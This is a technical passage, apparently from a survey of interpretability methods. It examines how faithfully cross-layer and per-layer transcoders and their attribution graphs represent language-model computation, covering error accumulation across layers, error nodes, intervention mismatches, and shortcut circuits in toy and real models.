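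Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, using about a million features for Llama. Their graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores in Anthropic's example, even though the CLTs left 20 to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The models and prompts differ, so we can't conclude from the scores that one CLT is better than another.

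Some of the mechanisms first seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku also appear in small open models. On the Dallas question, for example, Gemma 2 2B used both the route through Texas and the shortcut. But the Neuronpedia report adds that error nodes are often so common that they block the important paths.

Most of these replications use models with no more than a few billion parameters. The circuit-tracer library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, but it needs transcoders that have already been trained. *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection for the Gemma 3 models, has PLTs for every model size up to 27 billion parameters but CLTs only for the two smallest (270 million and 1 billion).

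Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a harder test because researchers already knew a good deal about the computation. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and that the boundary moves with the starting year. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and an L0 of 79, drew an attribution graph for this one prompt, and then tested the graph's most influential features on other starting years.

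The CLT yielded relevant, interpretable features without the specialized experiments of the earlier study, but several worked differently from the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. A fourth favoured even answers after odd starting years, which has no obvious use in this task. In ordinary text, it was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

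Part of the difference may come from Goodfire's choice of features. The earlier study combined evidence from many prompts, while Goodfire selected features from a single graph, which favours features specific to 11. The Neuronpedia report also suggests sparsity as a cause. Sparse training encourages a dictionary to describe each input with few active features, which can lead it to learn many special cases instead of one general rule.

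The lookup table features for addition may have the same origin. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs don't recover that structure. In the Neuronpedia report, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry because their training preserves information but not the relations between representations. They describe an attribution graph as an execution trace, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They suggest merging graphs from many related prompts to recover the general method.

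## How approximation errors grow with depth

Small transcoder errors at each layer cause three problems in a deep network. If researchers replace many MLPs with transcoders, the residual stream drifts away from the original model's. If they add error terms to prevent the drift, the stream stays correct, but part of each node's input remains unexplained. And even when every value in a graph is right, the graph may wrongly predict what happens when someone changes one of them. Reducing one of these errors doesn't necessarily reduce the others.

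### Errors in the residual stream

Let h_l be the original model's residual stream just before layer l, at all token positions together, and let h′_l be the stream in a replacement model. The activation error is the difference, e_l = h′_l − h_l. If F_l(h) is everything that layer l adds to the stream, the original model computes

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The replacement model adds F_l(h′_l) + n_l instead, where n_l is the new error, the amount by which the transcoder misses what the MLP would have produced from the same altered stream. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

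e_(l+1) = e_l + F_l(h_l + e_l) − F_l(h_l) + n_l

For a small error, the change in F_l is roughly J_l e_l, where J_l is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. Therefore

e_(l+1) ≈ (I + J_l) e_l + n_l

The identity matrix I appears because the residual stream carries the old error forward. The term J_l e_l is the layer's response to that error, which may amplify or partly cancel it.

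Suppose a model has 100 layers and each adds a new error of length 1. The table gives the approximate length of the total error after the last layer. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any model.

| What each layer does to the existing error | New errors uncorrelated | New errors aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinks it by 5% | 3.2 | 20 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10 | 100 |
| Grows it by 5% | 410 | 2,600 |

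If each of 100 layers adds an error of length 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, they add up like the steps of a random walk, and their sum has a typical length of √100, or 10. If the errors all point in the same direction, their sum has length 100. If each layer also shrinks the error it receives by 5%, the aligned total is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which levels off at 20, so making the model deeper would hardly increase it. If each layer instead enlarges the error it receives by 5%, the first layer's error alone ends up about 125 times as long as it started.

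An error's length matters only relative to the length of the stream. Suppose each layer writes a vector of length 10, uncorrelated with the others, so that the stream has a length of about 100 after 100 layers. Suppose also that each layer adds a new error of length 1, which is 10% of its output. If later layers leave the errors unchanged, the total error is about 10% as long as the stream when the errors are uncorrelated, and about as long as the stream when they are aligned.

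Real layers shrink errors in some directions and amplify them in others, so no single percentage describes their effect. The new errors added at each layer can also vary in size. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders on the original model's activity, but in a replacement model, earlier errors alter the residual stream the transcoders receive, which may make their output less accurate.

### Replacing every MLP

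The 50% agreement on the top token in the 18-layer research model comes from deliberately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. When two tokens have similar scores, a small error can change which one ranks first, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tests accumulation more directly by varying how many layers of a 12-layer image model the transcoder replaces, with each replaced layer feeding the next. The table shows the percentage of images the model classified correctly in two datasets.

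| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| Last 2 | 61.2 | 80.6 |
| Last 5 | 62.1 | 80.4 |
| Last 9 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| All 12 | 51.1 | 68.9 |

Poor transcoders at particular layers don't explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, reconstructions were worst around the eighth to tenth layers, where the transcoder explained about 86% of the variance in the MLP output. Yet replacing the last five layers, which include those three, did not lower accuracy. Reconstructions were almost perfect in the first layers, but adding the first three to the replacement lowered accuracy by another 3.7 points. We would expect this if early errors do more damage because they pass through more layers, although the computation in early layers may also be harder to replace.

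Small differences in how well transcoders approximated each layer also led to large differences in the full replacement's accuracy. In a version of the model that divides images into smaller patches, transcoders with one sparsity rule explained 95% of the variance on ImageNet-100, averaged over layers, and transcoders with another explained 91%. With all 12 layers replaced, the first set classified 83.1% of images correctly and the second 70.8%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

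Errors did much less harm when they affected only one token position. The image model has a special token whose final vector determines the classification. Replacing the MLP outputs for that token alone, in all 12 layers, left accuracy at 80.9% on ImageNet-100, slightly above the original model's. Attention probably helps by continually bringing in unaltered information from the rest of the image.

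*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement in Qwen 3 language models with 28 to 40 layers. The team used per-layer transcoders and tested 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from stored facts. The replacement models matched the original models' top token on 146 to 148 of the 150 prompts (97.3 to 98.7%).

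These results don't show that transcoders work better in the deeper models, because the two studies used different prompts, models and types of transcoder. Mao and colleagues used prompts that end partway through a structured record, which narrows the choice of next token. When deciding what to do with a fact, for example, the model has to choose one of four words. Ameisen and colleagues selected varied text on which the model was unsure.

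It is also unclear how far the Qwen replacement models could have diverged from the original models. Mao and colleagues draw their graphs using frozen attention and error terms, but they don't say whether they used either in the agreement test. With all the error terms included, agreement would be perfect apart from rounding, however poor the transcoders were.

The vision results use yet another scale, classification accuracy, which doesn't measure agreement with the original model. Accuracy stays the same when the replacement changes one wrong answer to another, and rises when it happens to correct a mistake. That is how replacing five layers could appear to improve the model on CIFAR-100.

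### Random and systematic errors

How quickly errors accumulate depends partly on whether they behave like noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. "Dark matter" is the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on the original activations, one to predict the squared length of the error and one to predict the error vector itself.

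The SAE errors are at least partly systematic. On new data, the first regression explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and the second explained 15 to 72% of the variation in the error vector, averaged over its entries. Neither regression would work on new data if the errors were noise. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

This could be a problem in deep networks because much of the residual stream stays the same from one layer to the next, so an error that depends on its contents could recur in a similar direction. The total error would then be closer to the aligned case in the table than to the uncorrelated one. But these regressions treat each layer separately and concern SAEs, so they don't establish that transcoder errors at different layers are aligned.

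Engels and colleagues divided each SAE's error into a part the regression could predict and a remainder. As SAEs became wider, the predictable part shrank, but in the middle layers the remainder stayed about the same for a given L0. They suggest that the predictable part contains features that a larger SAE would learn. The remainder seems to have fewer such features, since new SAEs trained on it had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. Both parts increased the model's prediction error in proportion to their size, so someone tracing a computation can't assume the remainder is harmless.

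A larger dictionary may therefore never remove the whole error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give a fitted curve for the share of variance that an SAE with D features leaves unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. The figure never falls below 18.6%, however many features one adds. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs anyone measured, and other kinds of dictionary might not have the same limit.

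Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the remainder. Choosing the active features with a slower search instead of the encoder barely helped. Adding a linear function of an earlier layer's SAE output helped more. Features at earlier layers therefore contain some of what one layer's SAE misses, which is encouraging for methods that share features across layers.

Researchers have disagreed somewhat about whether these errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found in 2024 that inserting an SAE's reconstruction into a model raised its prediction error more than a random change of the same size did. Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later compared SAE errors with random changes in the direction of the difference between two real activity vectors, and found that the SAE errors were no more harmful than these changes.

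The later comparison seems fairer because a vector with random entries may point mostly in directions the model hardly uses, while the differences between real activation vectors point in directions that carry information. SAE errors therefore don't seem uniquely bad, but they do affect the model more than random noise does. So estimating the recursion's J_l from how layers respond to random noise could give a value that is too small.

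Common measures of reconstruction can also make an error look smaller than it is. In Delisle and Tan (2026), *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the problem is a single direction that accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of several models. It comes from a few extremely large values, often on particular tokens. If that direction has a share w of the variance, the total share left unexplained is

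U = w · U_1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

where U_1 is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U_rest is the unexplained share of everything else. Suppose w is 0.999, the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly, and it misses a third of the rest. Then U is only 0.03%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

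The study's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In Qwen, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by about a third at the same sparsity. Normalizing the activity before training also reduces the problem substantially. The study covers SAEs on the residual stream, and the problem may be milder in transcoders that predict MLP outputs. Still, a reported error of less than 1% per layer is not enough to conclude that 100 replaced layers would work.

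### Explanations that end at error nodes

Error terms make a local replacement model's residual stream and output match the original model's exactly, but they don't show how the missing part was computed, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop at an error node.

Suppose features and tokens supply 90% of every node's input, and error nodes supply the other 10%. One step back from the output, 90% of the influence is on explained paths. This falls to 73% (0.9³) after three steps, 35% after 10, and 4% after 30. To keep 73% over 30 steps, features and tokens would have to supply about 99% of each node's input. This is again an illustration, since real errors are unevenly spread.

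The steps here are edges in the graph, not layers of the model, so a graph for a 100-layer model could have short paths if each feature wrote directly to many later layers. The completeness and replacement scores measure these losses on real graphs.

An average can hide a complete failure on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, refused by Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which scrambled spelling and capital letters disguised some of the words. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the assistant's reply, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to whatever in those words had triggered it. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that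 matter.

Error nodes can also carry much of the computation in ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues discuss circuits that Marks and colleagues (2025) built from SAE features and error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted these circuits, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This makes sense because the stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an SAE's error there can affect information from any of them, whereas an MLP's output is only one term in that sum.

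"Dark matter" now refers to several different quantities, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing them. It can mean the share of variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, the share of influence in a graph that passes through error nodes, or the share of prompts for which researchers find no satisfying explanation. An SAE for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, while attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because even a small error vector may contain the one feature that a path depends on.

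### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose feature A activates feature B in a graph, and B activates feature C. If the graph is right, suppressing A in the original model should weaken C. Error terms don't make such predictions correct, because they are constants recorded on the unchanged prompt.

In one dimension, suppose an MLP outputs 2 when its input is 1, and its output rises by 5 for each unit of input. The transcoder outputs 1.9 at the same input, and its output rises by only 2 per unit. Adding an error term of 0.1 to the transcoder's output makes it match the MLP's at that input. If the input increases to 1.1, the MLP outputs 2.5, but the transcoder plus the same error term gives only 2.2.

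The same mismatch can build up over layers. Let p_l be the change that an intervention has caused in the original model's stream by layer l, and q_l the change in the local replacement model's stream. If J_l and Ĵ_l are the derivative matrices of the two models' layers, then for small changes the gap between them, g_l = q_l − p_l, follows

g_(l+1) = (I + Ĵ_l) g_l + (Ĵ_l − J_l) p_l

This recursion has the same form as the one for activation errors. The gap starts at zero because both models receive the same intervention, and each layer adds a new error whenever the two models' derivatives differ. Training a transcoder to match an MLP's outputs doesn't directly train it to match the MLP's derivatives.

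Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap in the 18-layer model. They changed the stream at one token position in both models and compared the resulting changes at later layers. In some tests they altered an earlier feature, and in others they added a random vector or a feature's encoder vector. They froze attention in both models, so the results don't include errors caused by changes in attention.

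One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have this error, because the squared length of their difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either one. So after one layer, the local replacement model could get the size of the change about right while missing its direction by about 37 degrees.

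The agreement worsened considerably over further layers. The predicted direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but its predicted size could become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions but made the predicted direction slightly worse and the predicted size much worse.

The researchers suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in magnitude. In the original model, an intervention that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number that normalization divides by, which weakens everything the next sublayer reads. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a stream vector of length 10 gives a length of 14.1, so the original information reaches the next sublayer at 71% of its previous strength. The local replacement model keeps dividing by 10, so an overestimate at one layer can lead to a larger one at the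 next.

Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results to cross-layer transcoders for direction. They had a lower squared error after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues think errors may grow more slowly in a cross-layer transcoder because its paths are shorter.

A separate test of connections between features gave better results. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it can be high even when the predicted sizes are badly wrong.

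The design of these interventions also affects what they can confirm. A feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, layer 3's output may partly depend on layer 2's. If researchers add the feature's contribution at both layers and let the model run normally, they can count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let only the later layers respond freely.

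With attention frozen, an intervention using this method is almost guaranteed to confirm a direct connection from A to B, because fixed weights determine that effect. The real test is whether C then changes as predicted. The case studies usually involved altering several related features at once, trying different layers as the cutoff, and using the one with the largest effect. Often the output didn't change much until a feature was pushed to a negative multiple of its original strength. The results therefore support the broad steps in a graph more strongly than its individual edge weights.

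### Training on the final output

Each transcoder is usually trained to match an MLP in the original model, so its training inputs contain no errors from earlier transcoders. *End-to-end training* runs the model with the transcoders in place and adjusts them so that its final predictions match the original model's. The transcoders then learn from inputs that include earlier errors, and training penalizes errors according to how much they affect the output.

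Training end to end can prevent a dictionary from wasting features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token position. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activity devoted 593 features to that direction, while one trained end to end devoted two. Delisle and Tan describe similar cases in which high variance makes a component look more important than it is.

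However, end-to-end training can hide errors by making them cancel. Suppose the transcoder at layer 10 writes one unit too much of a Texas feature and the one at layer 11 writes one unit too little. If nothing reads the feature in between, the final output is exactly right, although both transcoders misrepresent what their MLPs do. A loss that depends only on the output does not penalize these errors.

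Braun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only to match the model's output learned different features when the random seed changed. Different sets of features could therefore produce similar outputs, so a good match doesn't identify the features the model uses. When they also trained the dictionaries to reproduce the activity of later layers, the features became stable across seeds. Ameisen and colleagues train their replacement model to match the MLP outputs of every layer, partly to keep its mechanisms close to the original's. They caution that even a perfect match on the training data wouldn't guarantee similar mechanisms, because the two models might still behave differently on unusual inputs.

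The GPT-2 experiment in the Neuronpedia report fits this concern, since training on the final output improved the predictions but not the replacement score.

Training a transcoder to match the final output doesn't directly train it to respond correctly to interventions. To train for that, researchers could change a feature, compare how the original and replacement models respond, and penalize the difference at each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues were optimistic about optimizing directly for mechanistic faithfulness but had not yet tried it.

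## When a cross-layer transcoder skips intermediate steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can match every MLP output exactly and still leave out a step the model takes, because an early feature can write the result of a later step directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper by Georg Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this in a network so small that the researchers knew in advance which steps it takes.

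### A two-step circuit with a known answer

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and the result is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand. There is no attention, only two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

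If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h is 1 exactly when c and d differ. Layer 1 has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. Layer 1 therefore can't be amplifying anything that layer 0 wrote, and has to turn e, f, g and h into a new feature.

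The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT features in layer 1 read only e, f, g and h and were active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 on any input. About two of its layer 0 features were active at a time, and the vectors they wrote to layer 1 supplied i.

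The CLT used eight features in all, and together they formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values of e, f, g, h and i all at once. The other four detected cases where a pair matched and cancelled the corresponding outputs. In a simplified version of this shortcut, the feature for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) would be

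ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Adding up four such features gives i without computing e, f, g or h first.

A graph drawn from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to i and show e, f, g and h as side results that nothing uses, but in the network i depends on them completely. The test for joint computation described earlier removes what the previous layer passes to layer 1, which then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 on every input.

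The PLT could have skipped the step too, since a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream when layer 1 reads it. The trained PLT did not, perhaps because one feature that reads e, f, g and h is easier to learn than four that read the inputs.

One commenter on the work cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The simplified shortcut does predict wrongly on one such input. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, neuron e is 2 and the network gives i = 1, but all four shortcut features are 0. A PLT feature that computes the same thing as the real neuron gives the correct result.

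Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than this. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and they would give the same outputs for every input. But changing an intermediate result would affect the two models differently, so the difference would matter to anyone who intervenes. Another commenter pointed out that a single layer is enough to compute the toy function, and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps.

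### Why training favours the shortcut

When both pairs differ, the network has three active neurons, two in layer 0 and one in layer 1. A CLT can replace all three with one feature that writes to both layers, which results in a much lower sparsity penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues penalize a feature of strength z by λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · z), where ‖d‖ is the joint length of its decoder vectors. If the feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joint length is √N, whereas the separate lengths add up to N. For 16 layers, that is 4 instead of 16. The tanh further reduces the penalty added by the extra vectors. The table gives the penalty, leaving out λ, for two values of c · z.

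| | c · z = 0.1 | c · z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature writing to 1 layer | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to 16 layers, joint length | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| One feature writing to 16 layers, summed lengths | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 16 features writing to 1 layer each | 1.6 | 12.2 |

For the stronger feature, writing to 16 layers instead of one raises the sparsity penalty by only 31%, while using 16 separate features multiplies it by 16.

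Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead use TopK, which fixes the number of active features. Training then doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors, and they can even help a feature get selected. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, the CLT keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers. A feature's score is its strength times the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with decoder vectors of equal length for all 36 layers therefore scores six times as high as an equally strong feature with only one vector of that length.

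The toy model doesn't prove that sparsity alone produced the shortcut. If the network's own five neurons were used as features, an average of 1.25 would be active per input, fewer than the two the CLT used. But Lange and colleagues rescaled each output to have a mean of zero, so "off" became a non-zero value that some feature may have had to write. The true circuit may therefore have needed more active features than that average suggests.

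Lookup tables also grow quickly. With m pairs instead of two, the same kind of network needs 2m + 1 neurons, but the simplified shortcut needs 2^m features, one for each way of making every pair differ. For 20 pairs, that is 41 neurons and about a million features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts like theirs may not be feasible for the computations in a real language model, in which case a transcoder would have to learn the intermediate steps. But a transcoder needs entries only for the combinations that are common in its training text.

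Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows a transcoder memorizing one such common case. The model being explained has a single layer and computes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On randomly generated data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature of the form

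p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

which recognizes p and writes the whole answer, so that one feature is active instead of three. The original layer has no special response to p. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. At p, the feature's output is correct. If the first input rises to 1.1, the first three outputs should be 1.1, 1 and 1, but the feature gives 1.1 for all three.

Memorization became more likely when p was more frequent or the sparsity penalty was stronger. This transcoder covers only one layer, so a per-layer transcoder (PLT) can also memorize and is not a fully reliable standard for judging a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A PLT has less opportunity to go wrong, though, because it has to match the model's activity again after every MLP.

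### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real model, so researchers have looked for indirect signs. If early features take over computation from later layers, a CLT should have more active features in early layers than a set of PLTs does. Lange and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, and aimed for an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they trained jointly with the same summed loss, the number of active features was similar at every layer, so the activity of GPT-2 itself doesn't explain the CLT's imbalance.

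In the larger CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, by contrast, Zhuo and colleagues found that the number of active features peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The first layers were an exception, with 13.8 active features in layer 3, although the first few layers were easy to reconstruct. Only about 5 to 12% of their variance was unexplained when every layer had 10 active features. Zhuo and colleagues, citing Lange and colleagues, attribute this exception to the fact that writing from an early layer to all later ones uses little of the sparsity budget. A CLT trained with JumpReLU and a sparsity penalty also peaked in layer 16, with 28.5 active features there and as few as 1.4 elsewhere.

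So the incentive seems to operate in an 8-billion-parameter model as well, but it doesn't push most features into layer 0. The small number of active features in late layers could mean that early features skip real steps, or that late layers mostly strengthen features that already exist, as in the Copenhagen chain. A CLT is supposed to merge features that later layers only strengthen.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using an existing CLT and PLTs from Gemma Scope. Their prompts included memorized texts, sentences they wrote and sentences from the internet. For each layer, they calculated the share of the positive contribution to the model's top prediction that came from features up to that layer. This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, but with the CLT, features in layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the contribution.

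This striking difference follows partly from how the calculation counts features. It assigns a feature's contribution to the layer where the feature reads, even if the feature writes mostly 20 layers later. Collapsing a harmless amplification chain therefore moves the chain's whole contribution to its first layer. The transcoders also came from different sources, so differences in their training may explain some of the gap.

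An October 2026 study looked at the decoder vectors themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, calculated how much of each CLT feature's writing goes to layers after the one where it reads. For a feature that reads at layer l, the share is

Σ_(k>l) ‖d^k‖² / Σ_(k≥l) ‖d^k‖²

where d^k is the vector it writes at layer k. A feature that writes equally to its own layer and four later ones has a share of 4/5, or 0.8. They applied this to one CLT for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, and compared each feature's encoder with the input directions of the neurons in the same layer.

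Most features that resembled no single neuron had a share above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like features had a share of around 0.5. In every layer tested, features that were more like a neuron wrote less to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of a PLT with those of the MLP it replaces, in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone matched the MLP equally well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. If the same is true of CLTs, the link to neurons implies that the features that write furthest match the model's own computation least well. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but call this investigation preliminary.

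The pattern could have other causes. A feature in superposition is spread over many neurons and so may not resemble any of them. If several layers compute it jointly, it should also write to several layers. A high share is also partly due to arithmetic, because a feature that reads at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and writes equally to all 26 layers has a share of 0.96. The measurement shows that CLTs use their long-range decoders heavily, but not how often this skips a step.

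### Two explanations of a memorized license

Skipped steps can change what a researcher concludes from a graph. The MIT license, a common software license, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model only recalls the memorized word or also applies general rules of grammar.

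The PLT graph had two important groups of late features at the word "or". One group promoted any form of the word "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, such as "build" and "install". The first group received input from features for software licenses and for the phrase "and/or", and some directly from words in the license. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and a smaller memorized correction selects the exact word.

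The CLT graph also contained a feature for saying "sell" and one that was active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active on all text. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Anyone working only from the CLT would conclude that the model looks up the answer and uses no general grammar.

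To check that the verb features were not specific to the license, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active where expected in 11 of the first 20 and in none of the others. Steering them with a strength of −0.7 made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a license the researchers had invented, the same steering shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms like "publishing" and "printing".

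These experiments changed the original model, so they are better evidence than either graph. They make it hard to argue that the verb features are meaningless. But they don't establish that the model normally uses those features to produce "sell", because pushing the stream in a direction that affects verb endings could change the prediction even if the model normally takes another route. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT's graph may be accurate for this prompt. The model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure is an artifact of the PLTs.

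A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that this CLT happened to miss one feature in the middle of the model. Lange replied that the loss function makes such omissions systematic and that the team was working on more case studies. One example can't establish which explanation is right. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which ought to be the easiest to describe. If that finding holds, a CLT is probably unreliable on the license too.

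### Possible fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising option is to change the penalty so that it uses the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of their joint length. Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, had tried something like this and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder vectors also varied more in length, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. Hansen suggests that a separate penalty on decoder length might help.

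The tanh may explain why the change did so little. In the table, a strong feature that writes to 16 layers gets a penalty of 1.00 under either rule, because the tanh has already levelled off. The sum changes the penalty substantially only for weak features. Applying a separate tanh to each decoder vector would keep the penalty growing with the number of layers. But it would also penalize a feature that really persists through 16 layers almost as much as 16 separate features, and avoiding that duplication is the main reason for using a CLT.

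Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. With a window of five layers, no single feature could write from layer 3 to layer 40, which should prevent the longest shortcuts. For example, an intermediate concept and the answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are separated by about 17% of the depth. In a 100-layer model, that would be 17 layers, too far for a single feature to reach. Steps in neighbouring layers could still disappear, as they would in the toy model, and a CLT could chain several windows to cover a longer distance. A concept that persists through 80 layers would need at least 16 features.

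Researchers could also discourage large differences in the number of active features between layers. The strictest version gives every layer the same number, which Zhuo and colleagues tested for other reasons. With 10 active features in each of the 36 layers, their CLT left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% when the active features could be in any layer. The average replacement score fell from 0.617 to 0.577. These losses are modest, but equal numbers don't guarantee faithful features. A layer may have 10 active features that do nothing important while an early feature still supplies the result. Lange and colleagues also warn that the rule could create spurious features in layers that compute very little.

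A more direct approach is to reward features for being active at the same time as the model's own neurons. In the toy model, this would favour a layer 1 feature that matches the neuron for i. It would work less well for features in superposition, which have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a related method on PLTs, setting each feature's encoder to a neuron's input direction, plus some noise, before training. In a PLT with about 256,000 features, this raised the share whose trained encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. For a CLT, this might improve what features read, but it would not restrict which layers they write to.

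Olah's proposal is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the MLP does. The method, *Jacobian matching*, penalizes the difference between their matrices of derivatives:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing both matrices in full takes too much computation, so Olah multiplies each by random vectors and compares the results. In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorized feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. A transcoder may be able to improve the match artificially by adding barely active features with large weights, which change its derivatives with little penalty. Olah also doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, the derivatives reflect both that feature and everything else those neurons help represent.

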